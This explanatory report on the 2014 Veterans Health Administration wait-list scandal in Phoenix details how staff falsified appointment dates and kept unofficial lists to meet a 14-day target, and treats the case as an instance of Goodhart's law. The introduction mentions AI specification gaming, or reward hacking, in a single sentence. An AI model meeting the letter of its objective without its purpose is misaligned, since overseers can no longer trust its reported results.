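# The Veterans Health Administration wait-list scandal as a case of Goodhart's law

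## What was the 14-day target, and what came to light in 2014?

The Veterans Health Administration wait-list scandal broke in the spring of 2014, when a retired physician and other staff of the veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, accused its managers of hiding how long patients waited for appointments. Investigators then found several thousand veterans who wanted care but were missing from the official waiting list. They also found that clerks had altered appointment records so that waits looked shorter. The hospital had been reporting progress towards a target of seeing patients within 14 days. By the end of May the Secretary of Veterans Affairs had resigned, and investigators were finding similar practices at other veterans' hospitals.

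The case has since become a common example of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI safety researchers study a related failure called specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which an AI system meets its literal objective without achieving what its designers intended. Whether Phoenix fits either idea depends on what the hospital counted, which day it counted from, and who entered the dates.

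### The target

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) is the part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that runs hospitals and clinics. According to *VA Health Care* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, the VHA then had 152 medical centres and more than 800 community clinics in 21 regional networks. More than 8 million veterans had enrolled, and the VHA provided nearly 80 million outpatient appointments in fiscal year 2011. The Phoenix VA Health Care System is a small part of the VHA, with a main hospital, the Carl T. Hayden VA Medical Center, and six outlying clinics, one of them about 180 miles away in Show Low. Sharon Helman was its director during the years discussed here.

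GAO's *VA Health Care* (2001) traced the VHA's waiting-time goal to 1995, when the VA decided that patients should get non-urgent appointments within 30 days of asking and gave its clinics until 1998 to comply. In fiscal year 2011 the VHA shortened the goal to 14 days because its records showed that nearly all appointments in the previous year had met the old one. But the VA's Inspector General, the department's independent internal watchdog, had been reporting since 2005 that the scheduling data were inaccurate, and GAO judged the reported waiting times unreliable again in 2012.

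It is unclear who chose the number 14. A senior VA official interviewed for the 2014 Stars and Stripes column *Did leadership by bold goals spark VA wait time crisis* did not know whether one person or a group had chosen it. The official thought the goal was meant to push clinics towards same-day care for patients who critically needed it, and conceded that the VA had not provided new resources to meet the new goal. A VA physician told the columnist that colleagues had laughed at the figure and then ignored it.

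Administrators could not easily ignore the 14-day target, because their performance contracts included waiting-time goals. Debra Draper, who directed GAO's work on health care, told Stars and Stripes that this had been true since at least 2000, before the VHA adopted the tighter target. GAO found that in fiscal year 2012 the VHA rated network and hospital directors on the share of patients waiting more than 14 days for a specialist, but on the share of primary care appointments completed within 7 days. The VA's public performance report used 14 days for both. "The 14-day target" is therefore shorthand for a group of measures that changed from year to year. The version that mattered most in Phoenix in 2013 was a goal of seeing more than 40 percent of new primary care patients within 14 days.

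### When a wait began

At the time of GAO's 2012 audit, all official measures of waiting time started from the desired date, the day the patient or clinician wanted the visit. A June 2010 VHA directive required schedulers to ask new patients for the first day they would like to come, record the answer regardless of which slots were open, and leave it unchanged even if the patient then accepted a later appointment. GAO tested 19 schedulers at four hospitals on hypothetical bookings, and 12 made at least one error that could have shortened the recorded wait.

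According to the news article *VA Mishandles Patient Wait Time Data* (2013), the VA told GAO in a reply dated 11 December 2012 that it was considering measuring new patients' waits from the create date, the day a scheduler enters the appointment in the computer. Senator Tom Coburn's *Coburn Amendment*, a paper supporting a legislative proposal, dates the change to 2013. From then on, the VA measured new patients' waits from the create date but still used the desired date for established patients, those the clinic had seen in the past two years.

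A create date leaves the clerk less to interpret, which answers part of GAO's complaint, but it misses any delay before the clerk makes the entry. If a veteran asks for a first appointment on 1 March, a clerk books it on 1 June, and the visit takes place on 10 June, the veteran has waited 101 days but the recorded wait is nine days. The VHA had used create dates before and had heard this objection then. In 2007 the Inspector General urged it either to book appointments within seven days, as its own policy required, or to go back to desired dates for new patients. The VHA rejected the recommendation.

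The Electronic Wait List, software the VHA released in November 2002, was supposed to cover the gap. A senior official had pointed out that the VHA's measures missed new enrollees and that staff were keeping improvised written lists of them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the final report on Phoenix, describes the rule in force that year. If a clinic had no appointment to offer a new patient, staff had to put the patient on the Electronic Wait List, and the date of that entry replaced the create date. VHA policy allowed no other list, on paper or in a spreadsheet. The VA's figures therefore counted no waiting time for a new patient who had neither an appointment nor a place on the list.

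### From the first complaint to the final report

Samuel Foote, a physician since retired from the Phoenix system, first contacted the Inspector General's office in September 2013 and met its staff that December. In February 2014 he alleged that potentially 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments. *Statement of Richard J. Griffin* (2014), the acting Inspector General's testimony to the Senate, gives these dates. The other principal complainant was Katherine Mitchell, medical director of the Phoenix clinic for veterans of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In June 2014 she gave the inspectors a folder of 69 enrolment applications from an outreach effort in late 2013. Phoenix staff had still not processed them more than six months later, although 18 of the applicants had written that they wanted care.

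On 9 April 2014, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs held a hearing on delayed care and preventable deaths and gave the Inspector General a list of 17 Phoenix patients who had died. Afterwards, both the committee's chairman and the VA Secretary, Eric Shinseki, asked for a wider investigation.

National attention came two weeks later with CNN's *Veterans languish and die on a VA hospital's secret list* (2014). Citing a recently retired VA doctor and other sources, CNN reported that at least 40 veterans had died waiting, many of them on a secret list, and that managers had devised the list to hide 1,400 to 1,600 patients who faced waits of months. Some later accounts date the story to 30 April, but a local television station had republished the text by 24 April. The Washington Examiner's *CNN*, a short notice of the story, put its release on a Wednesday evening, which was 23 April.

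On 28 May the VA Office of Inspector General published an interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). Inspectors had found about 1,400 veterans properly entered on the Phoenix Electronic Wait List and another 1,700 waiting for primary care who were not on it. They already considered improper scheduling a problem throughout the VHA and had work under way or planned at 42 facilities. They reached no conclusion about the alleged deaths because they were still collecting medical records, death certificates and autopsy results.

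Shinseki, a retired four-star general who had led the VA for five years, resigned two days later, on 30 May. In a speech that morning to an organisation for homeless veterans, he said he had been too trusting and had accepted reports on waiting times that he now knew to be misleading. He added that he could not explain the lack of integrity among some hospital leaders. His explanation did not address the target itself. In an interview the previous summer, later cited by Stars and Stripes, he had said he did not regret setting bold objectives.

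The final report followed on 26 August. By then the number of veterans waiting outside the official list had risen from 1,700 to more than 3,500. The inspectors concluded that Phoenix executives and senior clinicians had known about the unofficial lists and improper scheduling. Shinseki's successor, Robert McDonald, accepted all 24 of their recommendations.

### The deaths

The figure of 40 deaths appears in two different claims. Foote alleged potentially 40 deaths but could not give the inspectors 40 names. The inspectors searched the hospital's records themselves and found 40 patients who had died between April 2013 and April 2014 while on the Electronic Wait List. That was the official list, so the matching number does not confirm that 40 people died while on a hidden one.

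A patient's death during a wait does not show that the wait caused it. The VA Office of Inspector General gave the example of a patient who is already seeing a VA cardiologist and dies while on the list for a primary care doctor. The inspectors examined the records of 3,409 patients, whose names they took from official and unofficial lists, hotline complaints, Congress, press reports and records of suicides. Of these patients, 293 had died. Physicians on the inspectors' staff reviewed 743 of the cases. Griffin told the Senate that the report included a deficiency only if a second physician agreed with the first.

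Inspectors identified 28 patients who had clinically significant delays linked to access or scheduling, 6 of whom had died. They also found poor care unrelated to access in another 17 cases, and 14 of those patients had died. They were "unable to conclusively assert" that the lack of timely, quality care had caused the deaths.

This wording does not clear the VA. Griffin told the Senate that the delays and lapses may have harmed veterans' health. He also said his staff had not applied Arizona's standard for medical negligence, since federal law left such judgements to the VA and the courts. The review was also incomplete, since the inspectors left urology for a separate inquiry, with a list of 3,526 urology patients who might have received poor care.

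One case in the final report shows how hard it was to determine whether delays caused deaths. An emergency doctor discharged a man on 28 September 2013 and asked for a follow-up visit within a week. Nobody acted on the request for two months. The man died on 30 November, and on 6 December someone called his family to schedule the appointment. The family believed that earlier treatment would have prolonged his life. In an email to colleagues, the hospital's chief of staff said earlier treatment might have made no difference, but he still wanted the process fixed.

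The inspectors also looked at suicides. Senator Richard Burr summarised the results at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *The State of VA Health Care* (2015). He said that nine of 77 veterans who died by suicide between January 2012 and May 2014 had experienced a delay in care, and that the delay was clinically significant in one case.

A Phoenix employee suspected that coworkers had changed the records of veterans who had died while on the Electronic Wait List, so that the list again showed them as alive. The inspectors traced seven such changes to an automatic routine that deleted any death entry without a date of death. They could not rule out tampering in earlier records, because until April 2014 the VA had not turned on the audit trail that would have shown it.

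### The "secret list"

CNN described a single list that managers had designed to hide waiting patients. The VA Office of Inspector General found several lists, which it called unofficial wait lists. Its interim report said only that these "may be the basis" for the allegations of secret lists.

| Where the names were | Veterans | How they came to be there |
|---|---|---|
| New Enrollee Appointment Request report | about 1,800 | Asked for an appointment when enrolling; staff did not work from the report |
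| Printouts from the telephone helpline | about 600 | Called for an appointment; staff printed the screen instead of booking |
| Pending "Schedule an Appointment" requests | 307 | Emergency and inpatient doctors asked for follow-up |
| Remainder of a 2012 backlog | 544 | Staff meant to move them to earlier appointments, which they never received |
| Closed urology referrals | 339 | Managers closed the referrals without first arranging other care |

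Some veterans appeared in more than one of these places. The names in the first group were in a standard computer report, so they were hardly secret. A VHA training guide had described the report in 2009, and a regional team had told Phoenix to use it in May 2013, but supervisors told the inspectors that they had not heard of it until April 2014. The printouts come closer to the popular idea of a secret list. Staff kept them in desks for days or weeks, and one batch turned up in a clinic drawer. To protect personal information, staff destroyed the printouts after entering the names, so the inspectors could not establish how many patients had been listed on them or how long those patients had waited.

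National data understated even the official wait list in Phoenix. In April 2014, the data showed fewer than 300 people on the hospital's Electronic Wait List, while the hospital's own system showed about 1,400. The VHA blamed a data entry fault, which technicians fixed the day after Phoenix reported it.

### The director

Helman had profited from the reported figures. In her self-assessment for fiscal year 2013, she wrote that she "drove tremendous improvement in primary care access", and the resulting rating earned her a 1.5 percent raise, from $169,900 to $172,449, and an award of $8,495. The VA Office of Inspector General found her claims inaccurate or unsupported, and the VA took back the raise and the award during the review.

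The VA dismissed Helman in November 2014. It accused her of failing to oversee scheduling, retaliating against whistleblowers, and accepting gifts from a lobbyist without reporting them. She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The next month, an administrative judge there held that the VA had not proved the charge about waiting lists, but upheld the dismissal, mainly because of the gifts. In 2016 Helman pleaded guilty to a false financial disclosure and received two years' probation. A law passed after the scandal had made the administrative judge's ruling final. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down that provision as unconstitutional and returned the case to the board.

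## How did staff make long waits look short?

A new patient's wait had two parts, and the VA recorded only the second:

*true wait = (create date − request date) + (appointment date − create date)*

In a hypothetical case, a clerk keeps a patient's 1 March request on paper until 10 May and then books a visit for 20 May. The patient waits 80 days, but the recorded wait is 10 days.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Concerns with Consistency and Transparency in the Calculation and Disclosure* (2022), a memorandum on later wait-time figures, gives a real example of the same arithmetic. A VA provider referred a patient to cardiology on 28 June, a scheduler created the appointment on 21 July, and the visit took place on 2 September. The wait was 66 days counted from the referral, but 43 days counted from the date the scheduler created the appointment.

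For established patients, the VHA measured the wait from the desired date, so the recorded wait depended on the date the clerk entered. Suppose a patient wants to come on 1 March and the first open slot is on 10 April. The recorded wait is 40 days if the clerk enters 1 March as the desired date, and zero if the clerk enters 10 April.

### Moving the dates

For its final report on Phoenix, the VA Office of Inspector General interviewed 79 people involved in scheduling. The inspectors did not ask everyone every question, so the totals differ for each scheduling practice.

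Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors asked how they chose the desired date, 10 said they used the date the patient wanted. The other 30 used the provider's availability or the next open slot, and 10 of these said they had learned to do it that way. A scheduler would find an open slot, ask the veteran whether it would do, back out of the program, and start again, entering the date of that slot as the desired date. The entry may have seemed honest because the veteran had agreed to the date, but the VHA's 2010 directive forbade the practice.

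VHA data for fiscal year 2013 showed a wait of zero days for 66 percent of established patients' primary care appointments in Phoenix. Some of those zeros may be accurate, since a patient due back in six months who comes on the agreed day has not waited. But three-quarters of the schedulers worked from open slots, so a recorded zero was weak evidence of a short wait.

Staff could also change the desired date after booking. The Clinic Appointment Availability Report listed appointments with recorded waits of more than 14 days, and supervisors told schedulers to review their own entries on it. Of 34 schedulers and supervisors who knew the report, 11 said they had "fixed" such appointments or had instructions to do so. Fixing an appointment meant rebooking the patient for the same date and time but entering a later desired date. Supervisors told the inspectors that the purpose was to correct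 errors, although one said he had told schedulers to change the desired date so that the wait fell below 14 days.

GAO's 2012 test had shown that errors were common enough to make the supervisors' explanation plausible. But a review limited to waits of more than 14 days catches mistakes that make waits look long and misses those that make them look short, so even honest corrections would have shortened the reported waits.

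Seven of the 11 described a method that also worked for new patients. They created a second appointment for the same date and time as the first, which erased the original entry and reset the create date. For example, a new patient booked on 1 March for 10 April has a recorded wait of 40 days, but if the clerk overwrites the booking on 1 April, the recorded wait falls to nine days.

Some advice from senior staff was harder to classify as gaming. In October 2012 James Felicetta, a former chief of medical services, answered a physician who had protested against adding 10 percent more specialty slots without more schedulers. Felicetta wrote that clinics should never use the "next available" scheduling function, which he called a "killer" on a 98 percent performance standard. He advised giving each patient a time frame, such as one month or two, which would become the desired date. The visit could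 then fall up to 14 days before or after that date, giving the clinic a 28-day range. Doctors ordinarily say when a patient should return, and VHA policy required them to, but setting a time frame becomes gaming when the clinic picks it to suit its calendar. Felicetta also urged the physician to discharge as many patients as possible and to screen incoming referrals "very aggressively".

### Holding back new patients' requests

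Before February 2013, the Phoenix staff who checked a new veteran's eligibility also booked the first primary care appointment, however far ahead it was. Long waits showed up in the data because most of the wait came after the create date. Then the head of the Health Administration Service, the hospital's clerical department, stopped the eligibility staff and the telephone helpline from scheduling appointments.

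From then on, a newly enrolled veteran got the helpline's number instead of an appointment. When the veteran called, helpline staff took down the details and printed the screen on a printer in another office. Clerks collected the printouts, though not every day. They were supposed to enter the names on the Electronic Wait List and later call the veterans to book a visit. Only about three people regularly did this for all new primary care requests, including those from the emergency department and the wards. Staff put one veteran on the list in March 2013, 93 in April and just over 850 in May.

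The new procedure shifted waiting time into a period that the VA did not record. The inspectors asked 55 staff about printouts, and 28 said they had made or received them. Of those, 20 had passed them on or kept them until someone came for them. One scheduler had let them pile up for two to three months, another had roughly 200 in April 2013, and the hospital's Northwest clinic was still using them in May 2014.

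In April 2014, more than 3,500 veterans were waiting outside the official list. About half had asked for an appointment when they enrolled, and nearly 1,700 of these had been waiting for more than 30 days. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report had counted 1,138 veterans who asked for an appointment at enrollment. They had been waiting an average of 200 days, and only 53 of them were on the official list.

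Most of the printouts the inspectors could count came from electronic files an employee had compiled that spring. The pending requests for follow-up after emergency or inpatient care were left over from a backlog that had exceeded 1,300 in December 2013. An employee said nobody had reviewed these requests since about August, but the inspectors could not confirm this.

The inspectors also read the records of 200 of the 544 veterans left over from the 2012 backlog, and 143 still seemed to be waiting. Managers had closed the urology referrals on two days in January 2014, when the department was short of staff. Of 115 affected veterans checked, 68 had not received a urology appointment, and the other 47 had waited an average of 167 days for one outside the VA.

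Some requests were lost rather than withheld to improve a score. In December 2012 a new clerk in the specialty clinics opened a desk drawer and found orthopaedic referrals dating back to September, some of them stuck to rotten food. Lost requests affect the data in the same way as deliberately withheld ones, because neither kind has a create date.

### Did time on the Electronic Wait List count?

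The Electronic Wait List should have made long waits harder to hide. Under the rule in the final report, a new patient's recorded wait began when a clerk entered the patient's name on the list. A veteran who spent 60 days on the list and then waited 10 days for the visit would have a recorded wait of 70 days.

The Phoenix hospital's 14-day goal for new patients counted from the date a clerk created the appointment and did not mention the list where patients waited before that. On 3 July 2013 a program analyst wrote that it was unfair to speak of success when veterans spent six weeks on the list before anyone called them. The appointment might be 14 days away once it was created, the analyst wrote, but "we're making them wait 6-20 weeks to create that appointment". The analyst thought the old system had been better for patients even when it booked them 8 to 24 weeks ahead, because they could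 use other services in the meantime or try for a cancelled slot.

In Phoenix in 2013, time on the list did not count toward the 14-day figure, as the emails said. The final report, which gives the rule, also confirms this. The data entry fault that hid most of the Phoenix list from national systems kept the time veterans spent on it out of the VHA's wait-time data.

The fault may not have been the only reason. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Pending Wait Time Using Create Date for New Patients* (2014), a set of national tables from after the repair, still puts people on the list in separate columns and leaves them out of the share of appointments more than 30 days away. The tables cover future appointments, so they don't show how the VHA calculated its score for completed ones in 2013. But they suggest that the VA could leave time on the list out of its headline percentages even when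 the software worked.

### The "Wildly Important Goal"

Helman called her campaign to improve access to primary care the "Wildly Important Goal". The hospital said it was a response to the 2,700 new patients waiting for care in fiscal year 2012. At first, the goal was for every primary care provider to have their third open appointment within seven days. Clinics outside the VA commonly use this measure, known as the third-next-available appointment. It skips the first two openings because they may only be last-minute cancellations. Posters around the hospital showed which clinics were meeting the goal.

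The third-next-available appointment measures how soon the calendar has openings. If a thousand people are waiting but nobody has given them appointments, the figure is low. The hospital's average for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to a low of about 12 days in August 2013, when about 1,200 veterans were on the Electronic Wait List.

The inspectors traced the improvement to two changes. In the autumn of 2012 the hospital identified 2,501 new-patient appointments later than 1 December, some almost a year away. It divided the patients among 43 providers, intending to cancel the distant appointments and offer earlier ones. The average wait fell to about 129 days by November. Some of these patients may well have seen a doctor sooner, but the 544 who never got a visit were also no longer on the calendar. The average fell sharply again between February and May 2013, from 111 days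 to about 18, as the hospital moved new patients onto the Electronic Wait List and schedulers held requests back.

Individual clinics could lower the figure too. A scheduler said nurses and providers had told staff to cancel appointments so that the third open slot stayed within seven days. In February 2013 Christopher Burke, the chief of primary care, noticed a provider whose next openings were one or two days away despite a considerable backlog. Most of that provider's 8 a.m. slots over the previous month had gone unused. Burke called this a "red flag" and asked a colleague to raise it discreetly with the providers.

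Other staff doubted the posters. In June 2013, an administrative assistant contrasted the 36.8-day average wait for new patients shown on a chart with the wait of a disabled veteran, which had already passed 60 days. The assistant urged managers to examine the method before Helman reported the numbers outside the hospital.

In July 2013 Helman announced "extraordinary" progress and changed the goal to the 40 percent target for new patients, with a deadline of 30 September. The hospital was at 36.7 percent. After the program analyst complained, an ethics consultation on 11 July concluded that the announcement had left out important information and could lead veterans to expect care sooner than was feasible. It recommended publishing the number of people on the wait list alongside the successes. The hospital did not do so at the time because, the nurse executive said, various clinics were still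 setting up their lists.

### Claimed and sampled waits

The inspectors tested the figures in Helman's self-assessment by drawing random samples of completed primary care appointments and searching the records for the earliest sign that each patient wanted care.

| Measure | Helman's claim | Inspectors' estimate | 90% confidence interval | Appointments sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, seen within 7 days of desired date (June to August 2013) | 86% | 59% | 49.5–68.0% | 80 of 26,382 |
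| New patients, seen within 14 days (August 2013) | 50% | 16% | 8.3–24.0% | 107 of 1,352 |
| New patients, seen within 14 days (fiscal year 2013) | 50% | 13% | 4.8–22.1% | 226 of 12,341 |

Helman presented the 50 percent figure as the whole year's result, but the hospital said it came from August alone. The samples are small and the intervals wide, yet each claim is well above the top of its interval. Even on the most favourable reading of the new-patient samples, the hospital fell far short of its 40 percent goal. Most of the discrepancies for all patients together came from wrong desired dates, while most of those for new patients came from the delay before a clerk created the appointment.

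Helman also claimed that the wait for the third-next-available appointment for new patients had fallen from 338 days to 22. Hospital officials could not produce any data for the 338-day figure, and their internal report showed a drop from 231 days to about 24.

For its interim report, the VA Office of Inspector General reviewed a random sample of 226 new-patient appointments completed in fiscal year 2013. The sample came from the data that hospital officials said they had used for Helman's appraisal. According to the VA's records, these veterans had waited an average of 24 days, and 43 percent had waited more than 14 days. The inspectors found that the average wait was 115 days and that about 84 percent had waited more than 14 days.

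All these samples left out people who had not yet been seen, including everyone still on a list. The 115 days are the wait for a first primary care appointment, not necessarily for any care, since at least a quarter of the 226 veterans had received some care from the Phoenix system, for example in its emergency department or mental health clinics.

### Burke's explanation

Staff were supposed to put new patients on the Electronic Wait List only when they could not offer them an appointment within 90 days, and more than 1,000 people were on it. On 4 February 2014 Burke wrote to the chief of staff to ask how the hospital could then be seeing half of its new patients within 14 days, or even a tenth of them. Cancellations freed the occasional early slot but could not account for half of all new patients.

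Burke saw two possible explanations. Staff might be leaving people on the list on purpose until a slot came up within 14 days, or they might be managing the list so badly that hundreds of later slots stayed empty. He had asked the clerical department whether clerks had orders not to book beyond 14 days, and was told they did not. His best guess was therefore that clerks were managing the list badly, booking only about 30 days ahead, so many of their appointments fell within 14 days. The next day he reported that he had checked random doctors' schedules and consistently found few new patients booked between 30 and 90 days ahead.

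A simplified calculation shows how far this could distort the score. Assume that every day has the same number of open slots, and that a clerk works through the list in one sitting and fills every slot up to a certain number of days ahead. With a limit of 30 days, 14/30 of the appointments, or 47 percent, fall within 14 days. With a limit of 40 days the share is 35 percent, and with 90 days it is 16 percent. The clerk books the same number of appointments within 14 days in each case, so the score falls only because more people have appointments.

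Burke used this reasoning to explain why the 14-day figure had recently dropped from 50 percent to 35 percent. He wrote that the clerks had become "more efficient and effective" at taking people off the list. Filling every slot for the next 90 days would greatly shrink the list, and might eliminate it, but would make the 14-day figure worse. Because better work lowered the score, the hospital could have reached 50 percent without anyone ordering a clerk to cheat.

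Burke was guessing, and his guess favored his own department. He blamed the clerks, who worked for another department, and relied on that department's word that there had been no such order. The schedules he looked at support his claim about empty slots but cannot show why the slots were empty. In March 2014, when a physician at the VA's Pacific Islands system asked him how Phoenix had cut new patients' waits from 238 days to seven, Burke wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

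According to PBS's *Ex-VA doctor says Phoenix veterans hospital report minimizes scandal*, Foote told investigators that administrators had instructed staff to keep a secret list to hide delays. The inspectors' evidence of deliberate falsification is stronger for the altered dates than for the missing names. Schedulers admitted altering dates, and at least one supervisor had ordered it. In their interim report, the inspectors asked whether veterans were "purposely" left off the official list and at whose direction. In the final report, they asked only whether the hospital had omitted them, and left possible action against managers until an investigation was complete.

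## Why did the target produce false records, and did the gaming stop?

In its final report on Phoenix, the VA Office of Inspector General blamed "many causes" for the false waiting times, including a shortage of staff and appointments, rising demand and an antiquated scheduling system. It added that new software might help, but that the main problem was a culture of manipulating data. These explanations call for different remedies, because hiring more doctors would relieve a shortage but would not stop clerks from entering false dates if managers still expected them to.

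Whatever the causes were, they were not peculiar to Phoenix, because investigators found the same practices across the country.

### How widespread was it?

In May 2014 Shinseki ordered an audit of scheduling throughout the VHA. Teams of senior VHA staff visited 731 hospitals and clinics between 12 May and 3 June and interviewed 3,772 employees. No team member audited a facility in their own regional network. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014), 13 percent of schedulers said they had been instructed to enter a desired date other than the one the veteran had asked for. Eight percent tracked requests outside the official software.

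In 76 percent of facilities, at least one scheduler reported being told to enter a different date. The auditors grouped the 731 sites under 140 parent facilities, so a single clerk at an outlying clinic was enough to count a whole hospital system. They had an average of about 22 answers per parent facility. If the practice had been equally common everywhere, about 95 percent of facilities with that many answers, rather than 76 percent, would have had at least one "yes". Only 20 of the 140 facilities had more than a quarter of their schedulers report such instructions, and none had more than three-quarters.

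The auditors also listed weaknesses in their own work. Their questions did not separate an order to falsify a date from a misunderstanding, or from the legitimate case in which a doctor's date overrides the patient's. Nobody tested the questionnaire beforehand or checked the answers independently. When schedulers answered the same question twice, a few minutes apart, the agreement score was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other errors probably made falsification look less common than it was, because some employees were reluctant to take part for fear of discipline and others had received training in the rules only days earlier.

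The Inspector General's investigators had opened cases at 93 sites by August 2014, and they confirmed that manipulation was prevalent throughout the VHA. By then they had substantiated only one case in which managers directed schedulers to cancel and rebook appointments to shorten the recorded waits.

### An unattainable target

The national auditors concluded that the VHA could not meet the 14-day target with the clinicians it had. They faulted VHA leadership for imposing the goal before finding out what it would require. A fact sheet from the Department of Veterans Affairs added that the VHA had applied the target inconsistently. Schedulers' ratings support the auditors' conclusion. On a scale from 1 (never an obstacle to timely care) to 5 (always), they rated the lack of appointment slots 3.0 on average, the 14-day standard and the shortage of schedulers 2.8 each, and training and software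 2.0 each.

Rob Nabors, the White House aide whom President Obama sent to review the department, criticised the standard more bluntly, calling it "arbitrary, ill-defined, and misunderstood" and saying it may have encouraged improper behaviour (ABC News, *VA's 'Corrosive' Culture Needs Reform, Top Aide Tells Obama*, 2014). In his summary, reposted in Daily Kos' *The VA Report to the President from Rob Nabors*, he also called the standard a poor indicator of patient satisfaction and quality of care. The national auditors gave the example of a veteran who might be quite happy with an appointment the following month, even though the visit could still count as a failure.

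Hospitals missed the 14-day target because it was impossible to meet, but that does not explain why they hid the misses instead of reporting them. The VHA's own ethics centre had described how this happens in a 2007 guide for managers. It warned that leaders who set unattainable goals "invite employees to game the system", and that they make matters worse when they care more about good numbers than accurate ones.

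### Pay and pressure

When critics blamed bonuses for the gaming, the VA replied that the target was a small part of an assessment with nearly 80 dimensions. This makes it less likely that directors falsified waits for the money alone. But access counted for more in some employees' pay than that reply suggests. In January 2014 Burke, the chief of primary care in Phoenix, told a doctor who was unhappy with his performance pay that there had been two access goals, "both heavily weighted" at 10 points each. One was the hospital's 40 percent target for new patients. The other was the wait for the doctor's own third-next-available appointment, which a doctor could shorten by leaving slots unused.

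Bonuses explain less about the clerks who entered the dates, many of whom seem to have wanted to avoid trouble. At one location, supervisors received lists of schedulers whose appointments exceeded 14 days, and schedulers automatically changed desired dates to keep their names off the lists. In the national audit, staff at 90 clinic sites said they had altered desired dates, nearly always on a supervisor's instructions. Staff at 24 sites reported feeling threatened or coerced, and staff at 14 said they had faced sanctions over scheduling. At two sites, employees said they had received written reprimands for refusing to enter false dates or for raising concerns. Most of these reports came from one person per site, and the auditors did not verify them.

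Griffin, the acting Inspector General, thought gaming had to become riskier. He told a House committee in June 2014 that once someone lost a job or faced criminal charges over it, "it will no longer be a game", according to the Durango Herald.

### Confusing rules, poor training and old software

Some false dates were probably honest mistakes. VHA policy required schedulers to complete a four-course curriculum before using the scheduling software, but by May 2014 only about 53 percent of Phoenix's primary care schedulers had done so. Nationally, about three-quarters of the schedulers interviewed described the desired-date procedure correctly, and just under half correctly described how to use the Electronic Wait List. Only 31 percent knew of the New Enrollee Appointment Request report, which listed about 1,800 waiting veterans in Phoenix.

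The desired date was part of the problem. The national auditors noted that the concept was unique to the VA and hard to reconcile with the ordinary practice of agreeing on one of the available dates. Of the non-clinical staff they interviewed, 71 percent said they had previously shown veterans the open dates and let them choose a desired date from those. Many said they had understood the rule only after recent training.

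A false zero in the records therefore does not prove dishonesty. But confusion cannot explain why some Phoenix staff went back and changed appointments with waits above 14 days, because a clerk who misunderstood the rule would have had no reason to single those out.

Old software explains the false records even less. The VA had been trying to replace its scheduling system since about 2000. One project ran for more than five years and cost more than $75 million before the VA cancelled it in 2009, and it produced no scheduling function that hospitals could use. Better software might have made the work easier, but someone would still have had to enter the date the patient wanted to come.

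### Gaming under the 30-day goal

The VHA knew about most of these tricks before it adopted the 14-day target. On 26 April 2010, William Schoenhard, the deputy under secretary in charge of VHA operations, wrote to all the regional directors about "gaming strategies" that some facilities were using to improve their access scores. He attached a list that a working group had compiled when the VHA was still using a 30-day standard, and warned that staff might have invented other methods since 2008.

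According to the list, some clinics refused to book more than 30 days ahead and told patients to call back another month. Some booked new patients without telling them, so that the patients were likely to miss the visit and the clinic could start counting the wait again. Staff reserved slots for a fictitious "test patient" and later gave them to real patients. Specialists sent referrals back for trivial reasons until an appointment came up within 30 days. The list also included entering the date of an open slot as the desired date, a trick that later became common in Phoenix.

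The attachment explained how to catch each practice. For instance, if a clinic met the 30-day standard but its calendar was full for the next 30 days, a reviewer should ask how. The clinic might have an honest answer, such as extra hours or referrals to private doctors.

The 14-day target therefore cannot have started the gaming, though it probably increased the pressure. The gaming may even have helped produce the target. The VHA tightened its goal because nearly all recorded waits met the old one, and Schoenhard's memorandum shows that senior officials knew some of those records were unreliable. Nobody knows how many were false, so we cannot tell whether accurate figures would have changed the decision.

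### Why the warnings had so little effect

The Inspector General had published 20 reports on waiting times and access since July 2005. A 2008 report examined alleged manipulation in one regional network. The VHA rejected the report's conclusions and all nine recommendations, arguing that the problems needed a national policy and that singling out one region was counterproductive. GAO judged the data unreliable in 2012, and in June 2014 it told Congress that problems with access, oversight and data were still delaying veterans' care.

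About six weeks after Schoenhard's memorandum, a VHA directive required facilities to certify every year that they were following the scheduling rules. In May 2013 his office waived the requirement for that year. An official who was present for that decision told the inspectors that hospital directors had resisted signing because the Inspector General might later find their certificates inaccurate.

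The directors completed a 19-item checklist on their own hospitals instead. Phoenix reported that it was identifying and avoiding improper scheduling and was checking its Electronic Wait List daily. Of the 127 other facilities that responded, 114 said the same about improper scheduling. The national audit a year later makes those answers hard to believe.

Phoenix was also warned repeatedly. In January 2012 and again in May 2013, its regional network found that the hospital was breaking the scheduling rules, and it demanded monthly progress updates starting that August. In July 2014 the hospital was still not fully compliant. Helman had told supervisors in April 2012 to report anyone, including herself, who ordered them to break the rules. She recalled hearing providers at a previous hospital tell clerks not to schedule veterans. Yet after the ethics consultation of July 2013, the hospital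 said it had produced a booklet for new patients but did not publish the length of its wait list.

In a 2013 government survey, 43.6 percent of Phoenix employees agreed that their leaders maintained high standards of honesty and integrity, compared with 49.6 percent across the VHA. The gap is small, and fewer than half agreed even nationally.

The Inspector General's emphasis on culture is most convincing for the altered dates, where staff knew how long the wait was and changed the record. The shortage of appointments explains why accurate figures would have looked so bad. Neither the inspectors nor the national auditors compared hospitals that tied pay to the target with hospitals that did not, so we cannot tell from their evidence how much of the gaming the bonuses caused.

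### The reforms

After the interim report on Phoenix, the acting Secretary, Sloan Gibson, removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. The VA also announced that it was suspending 2014 performance awards for VHA executives. Within weeks it had trained about 10,000 schedulers and allocated $393 million to speed up care, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with Acting Veterans Affairs Secretary Sloan Gibson*.

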